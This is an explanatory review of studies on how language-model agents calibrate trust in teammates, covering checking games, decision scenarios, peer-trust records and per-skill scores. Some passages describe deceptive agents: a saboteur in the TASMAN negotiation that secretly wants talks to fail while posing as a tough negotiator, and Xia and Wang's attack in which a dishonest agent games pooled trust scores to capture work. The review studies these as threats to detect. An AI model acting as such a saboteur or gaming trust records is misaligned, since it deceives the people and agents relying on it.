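When an agent has to give something up to check on a teammate, whether it checks shows how far it trusts that teammate. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen of MIT used this idea to follow six language models as they gained and lost trust over a series of games. Chu and Huang had seven models, most of them newer, make decisions about imperfect partners. They calculated the best choice for each decision, so their results also show whether the models trusted their partners the right amount.

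### The escape-room game

In Chen's game, four agents called A, B, C and D need a four-part password to escape. Each agent holds one arithmetic puzzle and knows only its own answer. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not what the answer is.

In each round, an agent can pass, check a puzzle or volunteer a password. A check costs one of the agent's four coins and reveals the puzzle, which the agent solves itself. If a volunteer's password is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and all others score zero.

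A, B and C run on the model under test, while D follows a script that determines when it is wrong. The other agents can discover D's mistakes only if somebody checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer dies after using D's answer.

Chen compared each model with a baseline in which it played at least 50 games with no memory of earlier ones. In the other conditions, the agents carried a running summary from game to game. D was always right in one of these conditions, which Chen ran five times per model. In the rest, D failed on a fixed schedule during a run of 11 games, with ten runs per schedule. D failed in game 1 only, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5. Chen measured checking only in games where D was right, so that any difference from the baseline would come from the agents' history with D and not from a mistake in the current game.

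### Less checking of a reliable team

The table shows the average number of checks per game by A, B and C together.

| Model | No memory | D always right | Change from no memory | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
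| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by less, and Chen describes the drop as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as much as it did without memory.

The agents' stated reasoning fits this pattern. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". Chen also argues that the models had not simply learned to save coins, because a model that was only saving coins would check equally little whether or not D had failed. This argument holds for GPT-5.1, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all checked more after D failed in game 1, but not for Sonnet 4.6, which made 2.20 checks per game when D was always right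 and 2.19 when D had failed once.

Also, only part of the fall in checking involved D's puzzle. Without memory, GPT-5.1 directed 7% of its checks at D's puzzle, or about 0.2 checks per game. With a reliable D, this fell to about 0.06. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from the other three puzzles, which belonged to copies of GPT-5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern, while for the two Claude models about a quarter of the reduction came from D's puzzle. The table mostly measures growing confidence in a team that kept escaping.

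### Suspecting the culprit or the whole team

The share of checks aimed at D is a better measure of trust in D specifically. After D failed in game 1, this share was 48% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 7% and 3% in the memoryless baseline. Both models normally started by checking the first two puzzles, but after D's failure they often checked D's puzzle first.

The share stayed at about 25% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, roughly what an agent would get by spreading its checks evenly over the four puzzles. Chen concludes that these two models respond to a failure by rechecking the whole team. The figures fit this conclusion for Opus, which checked more than it did with a reliable D and spread the extra checks around. Sonnet made no extra checks, so it showed no clear reaction to a single early failure.

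The difference between the models also shrinks after repeated failures. When D failed in both of the first two games, Opus directed 53% of its later checks at D, and Sonnet 57%. Both models can single out an unreliable teammate, but they seem to need more evidence than GPT-5.1.

Rechecking everyone makes sense if an agent can't tell who made the mistake. A volunteer's death shows that part of the password was wrong, but not which part. But if a checked puzzle has already revealed a conflict over D's answer, checking the others wastes coins. Chen's averages don't separate these two situations.

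### Failures close together and far apart

Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D after D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% after D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%. The models seem to have judged D unreliable only when its two failures came in a row.

Beta reputation would not produce this difference. After 11 games with two failures, D's score is 10/13, or 0.77, regardless of when the failures occurred. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score is 0.79 when the failures are further apart and 0.80 when they are closer together, because one failure is more recent in the first case. Chen suggests that the models represent trust as a compressed story about the teammate instead of a count. This is plausible because the agents' memory between games was a written summary.

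Part of the difference may come from how Chen averaged the results. When D fails in games 1 and 2, all nine games in the average come after both failures, but when D fails in games 1 and 5, three of the nine come after only the first. The averaging can't explain Sonnet's result, because Sonnet's share after two separated failures was no higher than after a single failure. It could explain some of the smaller difference for Opus.

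The models also differed in how they treated a teammate that failed after a good start. By games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if D had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55% if D had failed in games 1 and 2, so an early good record seemed to protect D. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, checking D more after the later failures (92% versus 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% versus 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Chen suggests that a failure reduces trust more when it breaks an established record, but the later failures might simply have mattered more because they were more recent.

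It is hard to say which reaction was better, because Chen didn't calculate how much checking the game called for. The rule that reliance requires p > 1 − c/L gives a rough idea. An agent with four coins that volunteers without checking D's answer risks four coins to save one, so it should skip the check only if D is more than 75% likely to be right. Starting from a beta score of 0.5, D would pass that level after three successes if it had never failed, six if it had failed once, and nine if it had failed twice. A run with two failures contains only nine successes, so somebody should have checked D in every game after the second failure, however the failures were spaced.

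After two failures in a row, both Claude models made about 1.2 checks of D per game. After two separated failures, Opus made about 0.8 and Sonnet about 0.5. The more frequent checking may therefore have been the more sensible response, and Sonnet may have checked too little when the failures were far apart. This calculation is crude because it ignores that one agent's check can help the whole team, and because 0.5 is a pessimistic starting score for an agent doing simple arithmetic.

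### The cost of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every condition, and GPT-5.1 had the highest. Across the schedules in which D sometimes failed, Flash's agents made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1's agents made 1.9 checks and survived 84% of the time. Among Flash's agents, 99% of deaths happened because nobody had volunteered and 1% because of a wrong password.

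This shows that constant checking can be dangerous when delay is. The result depends on a rule that eliminates an agent in every round without a volunteer, and a team reviewing a contract with no deadline would face no such penalty. It is also unclear whether Flash hesitated because it didn't trust its teammates or because it was generally indecisive.

Chen links forming trust to higher scores, but GPT-5.4 mini is an exception. With a reliable D, it averaged 3.44 coins per agent, compared with 3.39 for Opus 4.6 and 3.08 for Sonnet 4.6, although both Claude models had cut their checking far more. GPT-5.4 mini did well because it had never checked much, and coins depend on how much an agent checks rather than how far its checking has fallen.

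The ranking also changed with the teammate's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.79 coins when D was always right but 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet's score fell only from 3.08 to 2.71. An operator might therefore prefer Gemini if it expects reliable helpers and Sonnet if it expects frequent failures.

These results come from five or ten runs per condition on one- and two-digit arithmetic, and Chen treats comparisons between models as descriptive. The large drops in checking are much larger than chance would produce, but smaller differences, such as those between early and late failures, could easily change with more runs.

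### Calculating the best choice

Chu and Huang fill the gap in Chen's study by giving every choice a known expected cost. Their 324 scenarios cover 23 kinds of teamwork, including resolving conflicting advice, allocating reviews and deciding when to take over a job. Each scenario has three consecutive decisions. The prompt states how likely the partner is to succeed, how its performance can change, what feedback each action gives and what everything costs.

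The best action minimizes the total expected cost from that point to the end:

cost of an action = its expected immediate cost + the expected cost of all later decisions, if they are made as well as possible

A program starts with the third decision and finds the cheapest action for every possible history. For each action at the second decision, it then adds the immediate cost to the cost of the best third decision, weighted by how likely each piece of feedback is. It does the same for the first decision, so the calculation includes how useful feedback from an action lowers later costs. Across all the scenarios, the program evaluated 10,652 decision points with about four options each.

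### A scheduling task with two domains

The scenario with three jobs of types X, Y and X resembles the problem of the helper with two track records. Delegating a job to the partner is free, but a failure costs 4 on the first job, 8 on the second and 12 on the third. The backup always succeeds and costs 1.80, 2.60 and 3.50, respectively.

The partner is in either a good or a bad state for each type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time in a good state and 30% in a bad one. According to the prompt, the states for the two job types are independent, and each has a 70% chance of being good.

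Suppose the agent delegates the first X job and the partner succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its X state is good rises to:

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.875

A software change then resets the X state with probability 0.4, making good and bad equally likely, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The chance of a good state falls to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner's chance of completing the last job is then 0.725 × 0.90 + 0.275 × 0.30 = 0.735. Delegating the job has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the 3.50 for the backup, so the agent should delegate.

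| | First X job succeeds | First X job fails | Agent uses the backup first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good X state after the first job | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| The same chance after the software change | 0.725 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Chance that the partner completes the last job | 0.735 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Expected loss from delegating the last job | 3.18 | 5.88 | 3.94 |
| Best choice for the last job | Delegate | Backup | Backup |

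An agent that used the backup for the first job would learn nothing about the partner's work on X, so it would have to use the backup for the last job too. Over all three jobs, starting with delegation costs 6.63 on average, compared with 7.54 for starting with the backup. About 0.23 of that difference comes from what the agent learns, and the rest from the lower cost of delegating the first job.

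The result of the Y job should not affect the last decision. To test whether it did, Chu and Huang showed the models two histories in separate conversations. The first X job succeeded in both, but the Y job succeeded in one and failed in the other. In both cases, the right choice is to delegate the last job.

This test is quite sensitive to distrust spreading from one domain to another. Delegation is best only while the partner's chance of success on X is above 1 − 3.50/12, or about 0.71. The correct estimate is 0.735, so an agent that lowered it by even three percentage points because of the failure on Y would switch to the backup. An agent that treated X and Y as one domain would estimate the chance at 0.46.

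The pair belongs to a set of 36 in which Chu and Huang varied the history or the rules behind it. The best choice changes in 31 of the pairs and stays the same in the other five. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose correctly in all five, so they must have ignored the failed Y job. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B each got one of the five wrong.

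Five pairs are too few to establish that a model ignores irrelevant evidence. Even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 57%. The prompt also told the models that X and Y were independent, whereas an agent that has seen 50 queries and four contract summaries has to judge for itself how relevant one record is to the other.

### How often the models chose well

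In the table, all-stage accuracy is the share of scenarios in which a model made the best choice at all three decisions. The third column gives average regret as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. The last two columns cover particular groups of scenarios.

| Model | All-stage accuracy | Average regret | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Paid a little more to learn (of 15) |
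|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect, so these decisions are not too hard for current language models. The other models made the best choice in 81–93% of individual decisions, far better than guessing, but their errors added up over three stages.

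Some of the errors had nothing to do with trust. Chu and Huang ended a scenario and counted an error whenever they couldn't read an action from the model's answer. Judging by the number of decisions the models never reached, at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors and at least 49 of Qwen's 158 were unreadable answers.

Models often reacted to evidence in the right direction but went too far. In one of the 36 pairs, a partner has passed or failed a quality check while working under a standard contract. The best choice is to keep that contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive, performance-based contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they bought more protection than they needed in both cases. A test like Chen's, which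 measures only changes in behaviour, would not have detected this excess protection.

### Paying for tests that can't help

The models overspent most clearly on tests. In 74 scenarios, an agent could pay to test one of two sources of work before starting, knowing that one of the sources might later be replaced. Testing was the best choice in 42 of these scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32. The seven models bought 108 needless tests out of a possible 224.

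All but one of these tests were on the source that would stay the same. That is the better source to test, because what the agent learns remains true, but the information still wasn't worth its price. In one scenario, a team could pay 0.30 to test a junior colleague, which would have reduced later costs by only about 0.05. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it.

In 61 of the 108 cases, the test would have had no value even if it were free, because no result could have changed what the agent should do next. Sonnet 5 bought 18 of these tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought 15. These models seem to treat knowing more about a partner as worthwhile in itself.

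Claude Haiku 4.5 bought a needless test in 21 of the 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worth the price, but it also skipped the test in 8 of the 42 where it was. Making the model more cautious would lead it to skip fewer useful tests but buy more needless ones. It needs to get better at telling the two apart.

### Failing to learn from ordinary work

An agent can also learn about a partner just by giving it work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice costs slightly more than another option but provides feedback that lowers the cost of later decisions.

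In one of them, an agent has to pick a shipping route, and two advisers have each suggested one. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.84, while following one particular adviser costs 1.86. But following one adviser lets the agent learn whether that adviser was right, while reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked. Over three rounds, following one adviser costs 8.68 and reserving both costs 9.28, so the agent should accept an extra cost of 0.02 now to save 0.60 overall.

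Claude Haiku 4.5 took the option with the lowest immediate cost in all 15 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice every time.

For seven of these tasks, Chu and Huang had a matching version in which the agent could buy an audit that gave the same kind of feedback. Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven, so it was willing to pay for information, but it made the wrong first choice in all seven versions where it had to learn from the work itself. It seems to recognize the value of information when an option is called an audit, but not when the information is a side effect of assigning work. Haiku 4.5 did badly in both versions, choosing correctly in one of the seven audit tasks and in none of the ordinary work tasks.

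Older models have a similar problem when choosing between partners. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B delegate arithmetic questions to one of two partners for 50 rounds. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each partner and how well each had done. In 30 runs, the models tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that favours partners it has little evidence about usually ended up with the better partner.

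The mistake here is committing to a partner after a few rounds, when there is almost no evidence of which one is better. Choosing the worse partner is not in itself a sign of bad judgement, because even an agent that tried each partner 25 times would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing the worse one do better. Using the worse partner for all 50 rounds also means only five fewer correct answers on average. In Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, prompting models to explore often worked less well than choosing partners at random.

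### Giving the models exact probabilities

Chu and Huang tested how much of the models' error came from misjudging the partner. They reran 24 scenarios, this time telling the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner. They compared only decisions where a model had the same history and gave a readable answer in both runs.

Of 396 such decisions across the seven models, 18 improved and 10 got worse. Most of the rest were already right. GPT-6 Luna corrected four errors and made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made no errors in these scenarios, made one with the probabilities. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek and Qwen each corrected two errors and made no new ones.

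Qwen's apparent gain was much larger, from 12 scenarios entirely right to 20, but most of it came from giving readable answers where it had previously failed to, which may have little to do with the probabilities.

The help was also limited. In the scheduling task, it would give a model four numbers, one for each combination of X and Y states. To decide about the last job, the model would still have to add 0.5075 and 0.2175 to get 0.725, convert that into a 0.735 chance of success, and multiply the chance of failure by 12. A model that struggles with these steps would gain little from the help.

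The probabilities may not have caused the new errors. Chu and Huang ran each model once per scenario, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some decisions would probably have changed in a second run of the original prompts. Running those prompts several times would show how many.

### What the two studies show about domains and stakes

Chen's game has only one kind of task, so it can't show whether a model trusts a teammate in one domain but not in another. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of the teammate from the effect of the task. D always holds the fourth puzzle, so an agent that checks that puzzle more often may distrust D, or may have learned that the fourth part of the password tends to be wrong. Giving D a different puzzle in each game would distinguish these two explanations.

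The price of a check and the starting number of coins are also fixed, so the game doesn't show whether models check more when they have more to lose. It does show that several models from late 2025 and early 2026 adjust their checking to a teammate's track record, which is necessary but not sufficient for calibrated trust.

Chu and Huang's scheduling pair provides some direct evidence about domains, since at least five of seven models kept X and Y apart when told to. Their evidence about stakes is less direct. Costs vary between scenarios, but none of the 36 pairs changes only the costs while keeping the evidence the same. A model that bought a needless test may have given too little weight to its price or failed to see that the result wouldn't matter.

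When deciding how to help a partner, some models seem to focus on reliability and neglect what a failure would cost. In one assembly task, an agent can pay 0.60 to improve either the timing of the work or the fit between its parts. Helping with fit would raise its chance of success from 0.55 to 0.78, while helping with timing would raise its chance only from 0.69 to 0.85. But timing matters more to the later jobs, so improving it leads to a total cost of 12.39, compared with 14.31 for improving fit. Sonnet 5 chose to improve fit. Across 74 such scenarios, it made nine errors on the first decision, eight of which involved helping the wrong part of the work.

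### Noticing that something needs checking

Both studies list checking among the available actions, which reminds the model that checking might be needed. In ordinary work, an agent first has to notice that a colleague's answer is doubtful. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this ability, including four of the seven that Chu and Huang used.

In each of the 1,000 tasks, an agent has to decide whether any of three candidates meets a list of conditions, and then calculate a figure such as a relocation payment. It has to ask other agents, which hold the necessary records. In one version of each task, one of them answers about the wrong place, period or measure. For example, the job requires a background check from March, which the candidate passed, but the other agent reports that he failed the check in April. The first agent can ask again, which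 only takes an extra round of conversation.

| Model | All-stage accuracy in Chu and Huang's test | Accuracy with reliable colleagues | Accuracy when one answer is about the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 98.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 99.3% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 92.6% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 7.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never made a bad decision when the prompt set out the probabilities and prices, but it asked a corrective question in only 47% of the tasks with a misdirected answer. Claude Opus 5, which Chu and Huang didn't test, did so in 91%, and its accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 90.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash bought tests in most of the scenarios where it should have skipped them, yet it often accepted an answer about the wrong month when asking again was free. How much a model checks seems to depend heavily on whether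 someone has presented checking as an option.

Huang et al. gave the agents no record of their colleagues' past performance, so the test measures attention more than trust. The models did much better when the problem was obvious. When a colleague failed to answer at all, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol followed up and still got 97.4% of the tasks right.

A general warning did little to help. The researchers added the sentence "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the instructions of four open models, including Qwen3.8 27B. With one misdirected answer, the warning changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and Qwen's fell from 7.7% to 7.4%. When they instead identified the faulty answer and told Qwen what to ask for, its accuracy came close to its level with reliable colleagues.

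## Giving LLM agents an explicit record of whom to trust

Qwen did much better when told which colleague's answer was faulty than when warned that some colleagues might be unreliable. A record of colleagues' past performance could give an agent similar help before anyone has spotted the error.

Developers can put past interactions in the prompt and let the model infer whom to trust. They can also have the model score each agent after every task and read those scores later. Or they can have the model report only what happened, such as two promises kept and one broken, and use ordinary code to compute the score.

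### Inferring trust from past answers

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether models use a history of their peers' answers. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, five past questions with the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The models then saw both peers' answers and reasoning on a new maths or coding question. After training that rewarded right answers, the models got 84–87% of new questions right.

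The researchers then swapped the peers, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record would have done much worse, but accuracy stayed at 81–89%. The models judged the new answers on their content and mostly ignored who gave them. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 20–49%.

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two stages so that the model has to use the history. In the first, the model sees only the past questions and answers, and either writes a profile of the peers or names the most trustworthy one. In the second, it receives that profile or name in place of the history, together with the new question and the peers' new answers. For small models, the method adds reinforcement learning with separate rewards for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and giving the right final answer in the second.

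Hiding the new question during the first stage turned out to be important. When the researchers rewarded Qwen 2.5-3B for naming the reliable peer in ordinary one-stage training, its accuracy on maths fell from 73% to 62%, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers. With two stages, it rose to 81%. (In these runs the model saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning.)

The main test used four peers, one always right and three always wrong. The table shows results on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when models named the most trustworthy peer and saw only the peers' answers. Only the two Qwen models had extra training.

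| Model | Named the reliable peer | Accuracy without history | Accuracy with history | Accuracy with history when the reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

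All five models gained from the history, but most could have gained more. GPT-5-mini named the right peer for 89 of the 90 questions and could have copied that peer's answer each time, yet it got only 79 right. Gemini 3 Flash followed its trusted peer much more closely, which gave it the highest accuracy while the peer was reliable and the largest drop when the peer began giving wrong answers.

The history doesn't include the correct answers, so a model has to judge which past answers were right. This probably explains why the small models did poorly on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B named the reliable peer only 40–53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 85–93% for the larger models. The effect on accuracy was also less consistent on GPQA. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100% on the 40 test questions, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 87.5% to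 85%.

These experiments don't test domain-specific trust. Zhou and colleagues drew the past questions at random from the same dataset as the test questions, and the same peer was reliable throughout. In one sample history, the peer who is right about accounting, nutrition and Tang dynasty poetry is also right about the next subject. A model that judges each peer on its overall record will do as well on this test as one that judges each peer separately by subject.

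Training on such data could teach the wrong habit. In the running example, a model that must name the single most trustworthy agent might pick the helper because of its 45 correct queries, even though the next job is a contract summary. Because the model can't see the new task during the first stage, its output at that stage would need to include a separate verdict for each domain.

### A negotiation with a saboteur

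*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, published in October 2026, compares the other two designs in a simulation called TASMAN. Five parties, including a delivery company, a transport department and a couriers' guild, negotiate five issues in a project, each with four options. A deal needs four of the five votes. Each party has private preferences and a minimum it should accept.

One party secretly wants the talks to fail but has to seem like an ordinary tough negotiator. The parties play 20 games about different projects and keep only their trust scores for one another from one game to the next. In every game, at least seven of the 1,024 possible deals would satisfy all four honest parties, who could approve any of them without the saboteur.

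The researchers compared three ways of forming the scores:

- In the free-form version, the model rates each party's conduct from 0 to 1 by criteria of its own choosing. Its new trust score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the rating.
- In the rubric version, the model calculates five measures from the transcript, such as how often a party helped to sink a deal that one more vote would have passed. It chooses how to weight them and then updates its score in the same way.
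- In the version adapted from beta reputation, the model only counts observations. A compromise that another party confirms is positive and a broken commitment is negative, while rejecting a deal is neither in itself. Code then computes the score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

The code scales the counts so that each game adds at most one outcome to a party's record. Three positive observations and one negative count as 0.75 of a good outcome and 0.25 of a bad one, which moves a new party's score from 0.50 to 0.58.

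The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, reached a deal in about 95% of games without any trust scores, which left little to improve. Each condition had ten runs of 20 games. In one setting, two of the four honest parties had instructions to bargain hard, and in the other only one did.

By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments, compared with 25% by chance. The best method depended on the model. Gemini detected the saboteur about 98% of the time with its own criteria but only 74–77% with the rubric, while Grok detected it 75–89% of the time with its own criteria and 96–97% with the rubric. The beta version detected it 89.5–95.4% of the time across both models.

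The paper therefore recommends the beta version when nobody knows which method suits a model. Its results for models with reasoning switched off only partly support this. With GPT-5.4 mini, the beta version reached 88–91%, while the other two reached 48–67%. But with Grok, the beta version reached only 74–82%, the lowest of the three.

The vagueness of the word "trust" weakened the free-form scores. When agents chose their own criteria, they gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise and almost none to blocking deals, so a saboteur that rejected everything could earn credit for consistency. In one set of Grok runs, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often described its constant rejections as predictable and reliable, although predictability alone is not what Mayer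 and colleagues mean by trust. The difference between the two groups' scores was much smaller when all agents had the same definition of good and bad conduct.

Detection also measures only whether the scores rank the parties correctly. In the beta version, honest parties scored 0.75–0.80 on average and the saboteur 0.42–0.51, which is close to the 0.50 given to a party nobody has met. Agents reported plenty of good conduct by honest parties but little bad conduct by the saboteur. An agent could safely use these scores to choose between parties, but not as probabilities in a rule such as p > 1 − c/L.

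### The trust-agreement gap

The scores alone did not significantly raise the share of games that ended in a deal, for either model in either setting. The researchers then gave agents guidance on using the scores. For example, they told agents that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best available, and that if one party's vote is already lost, a proposal has to satisfy everyone else.

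With guidance, Grok's agreement rate was higher than without trust scores, by 9 to 12 percentage points with two hard bargainers and by 12.5 to 23 points with one. Gemini gained less, although its free-form scores were more accurate. Its agreement rate did not change significantly with two hard bargainers and rose by at most 16 points with one.

Some of this guidance is ordinary negotiating advice, which might help even if the scores were meaningless. To test this, the researchers gave agents the same guidance but fixed every score at 0.5. In three of the four combinations of model and setting, the agreement rate was 5 to 5.5 points lower than without trust scores, and in the fourth it was 3.5 points higher. With random scores, the rate changed by −3 to +10 points, and none of these changes was significant.

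The 10-point rise came from Grok with one hard bargainer, the same case that produced the 23-point gain, so chance or the advice itself may explain part of that gain. But Grok's own free-form scores raised agreement 13 points more than random scores did, a significant difference, so the information in them mattered.

The paper calls the unused value of the scores the trust-agreement gap:

trust-agreement gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with its scores, under any instructions for using them − the rate it actually reaches

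Nobody can try every possible instruction, but any instruction that works better gives a lower bound on the gap. Guidance changes how the games go and therefore which scores the agents form, so comparing runs with and without guidance would not be enough. The researchers added a replay condition, in which agents with guidance received Grok's scores from the unguided runs, game by game. The table shows the agreement rates with one hard bargainer.

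| How Grok formed its scores | Scores without guidance | The same scores replayed with guidance | Guidance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

For the beta version, the gap is at least 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 points. Better use of the same scores would have produced a deal in at least 47% of the games that ended without one. The replayed runs did about as well on average as those with guidance from the start, so the improvement came from using the scores differently, not from forming better scores.

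These gaps partly reflect how badly the unguided agents did. Grok agreed in 45.5% of games without any trust scores, and in 10 points fewer with beta scores but no guidance. A comparison with fixed scores under the same guidance isolates the effect of the information, which was 12.5 to 17 points. With two hard bargainers, the estimated gaps were 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

Many of the failures were near misses, in which a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected a deal that every honest party could have accepted. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. Some agents reasoned that the deal would fail anyway, so they might as well reject it.

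### Records that change whom an agent asks

A similar gap appears in question answering. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage of text. Only two of the six passages contained useful evidence. An algorithm chose whose answer each agent would read and learned from the quality of the agent's revised answer.

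When the algorithm kept its record from 40 earlier questions, agents more often read the answer of a peer that had useful evidence, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma 4 31B. But the score for final answers changed by only −1.3 and +0.2 points respectively, neither distinguishable from zero. Agents saw the chosen peer's answer but not its record, so the record gave them no reason to believe the answer. When the two disagreed, Qwen adopted the peer's answer only about a quarter of the time.

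Chu and colleagues also let the models choose which peers to consult, after showing them how often they had consulted each one and the average reward. Qwen's answers scored 0.252 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.293 when the algorithm chose and 0.273 when the choice was random. Gemma did slightly better than random but worse than the algorithm. Both models kept returning to the same few peers. The prompt also contained nine technical measurements per peer, which may have worsened their choices, but the result is a reason to let code make simple choices between peers.

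### Separate scores for different skills

In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) built a record of whom to trust that depends on the question. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents what kind of question it is, so nobody has to list the domains in advance. A fixed rule raises a peer's score for similar questions when it answers correctly and lowers it when it answers wrongly.

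The peers were three small models, one chosen for maths, one for questions about retrieved documents and one for code. On six benchmarks in other subjects, sending each question to the peer with the highest score gave about 60.7% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the best single peer and 59.1% for a majority vote. Picking the best peer for each part of each benchmark with hindsight would have given 60.8%, so using the record worked nearly as well as knowing in advance which peer was best for each part. However, Feng and colleagues told the system after every question which peers had been right, and such complete feedback is rarely available in ordinary work.

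In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) studied when it is worth giving an agent a separate trust score for each skill. In simulations, partly pooled scores for each skill beat one overall score only when agents differed a lot, evidence on each skill was scarce and the skills were correlated. They then examined 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music, but separate scores helped only slightly.

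They also found that borrowing evidence between skills gives dishonest agents an opening. Their pooled score is a weighted average of an agent's success rates. Suppose an agent has one perfect result on an easy skill and none on a valuable one, and evidence from the easy skill counts at a tenth of its normal weight. The agent's score for the valuable skill is:

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

Reducing the weight doesn't help because it cancels out. In Xia and Wang's attack, an agent of this kind captured the work, and the average shortfall in competence compared with the best available agents rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing to borrow evidence for agents with no direct results limits the damage, though an attacker can get around this with some extra effort.

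Beta reputation's imaginary success and failure would reduce the score in this example to 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. But a thousand perfect results on the easy skill would raise it to 101/102, or 0.99. A safe rule therefore needs to limit how much work in other domains can raise an agent's score.

### A sketch of a per-domain record

The design below is a construction that combines these parts. The researchers discussed here tested some of them separately, but not the whole.

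After each job, the LLM reports facts rather than a score. It picks the domain from a short fixed list and records whether the result was right, wrong or unverified, and how it was checked. For example, it might report a contract summary as wrong because a lawyer found that it omitted a termination clause. It separately reports any work the helper falsely claimed to have done.

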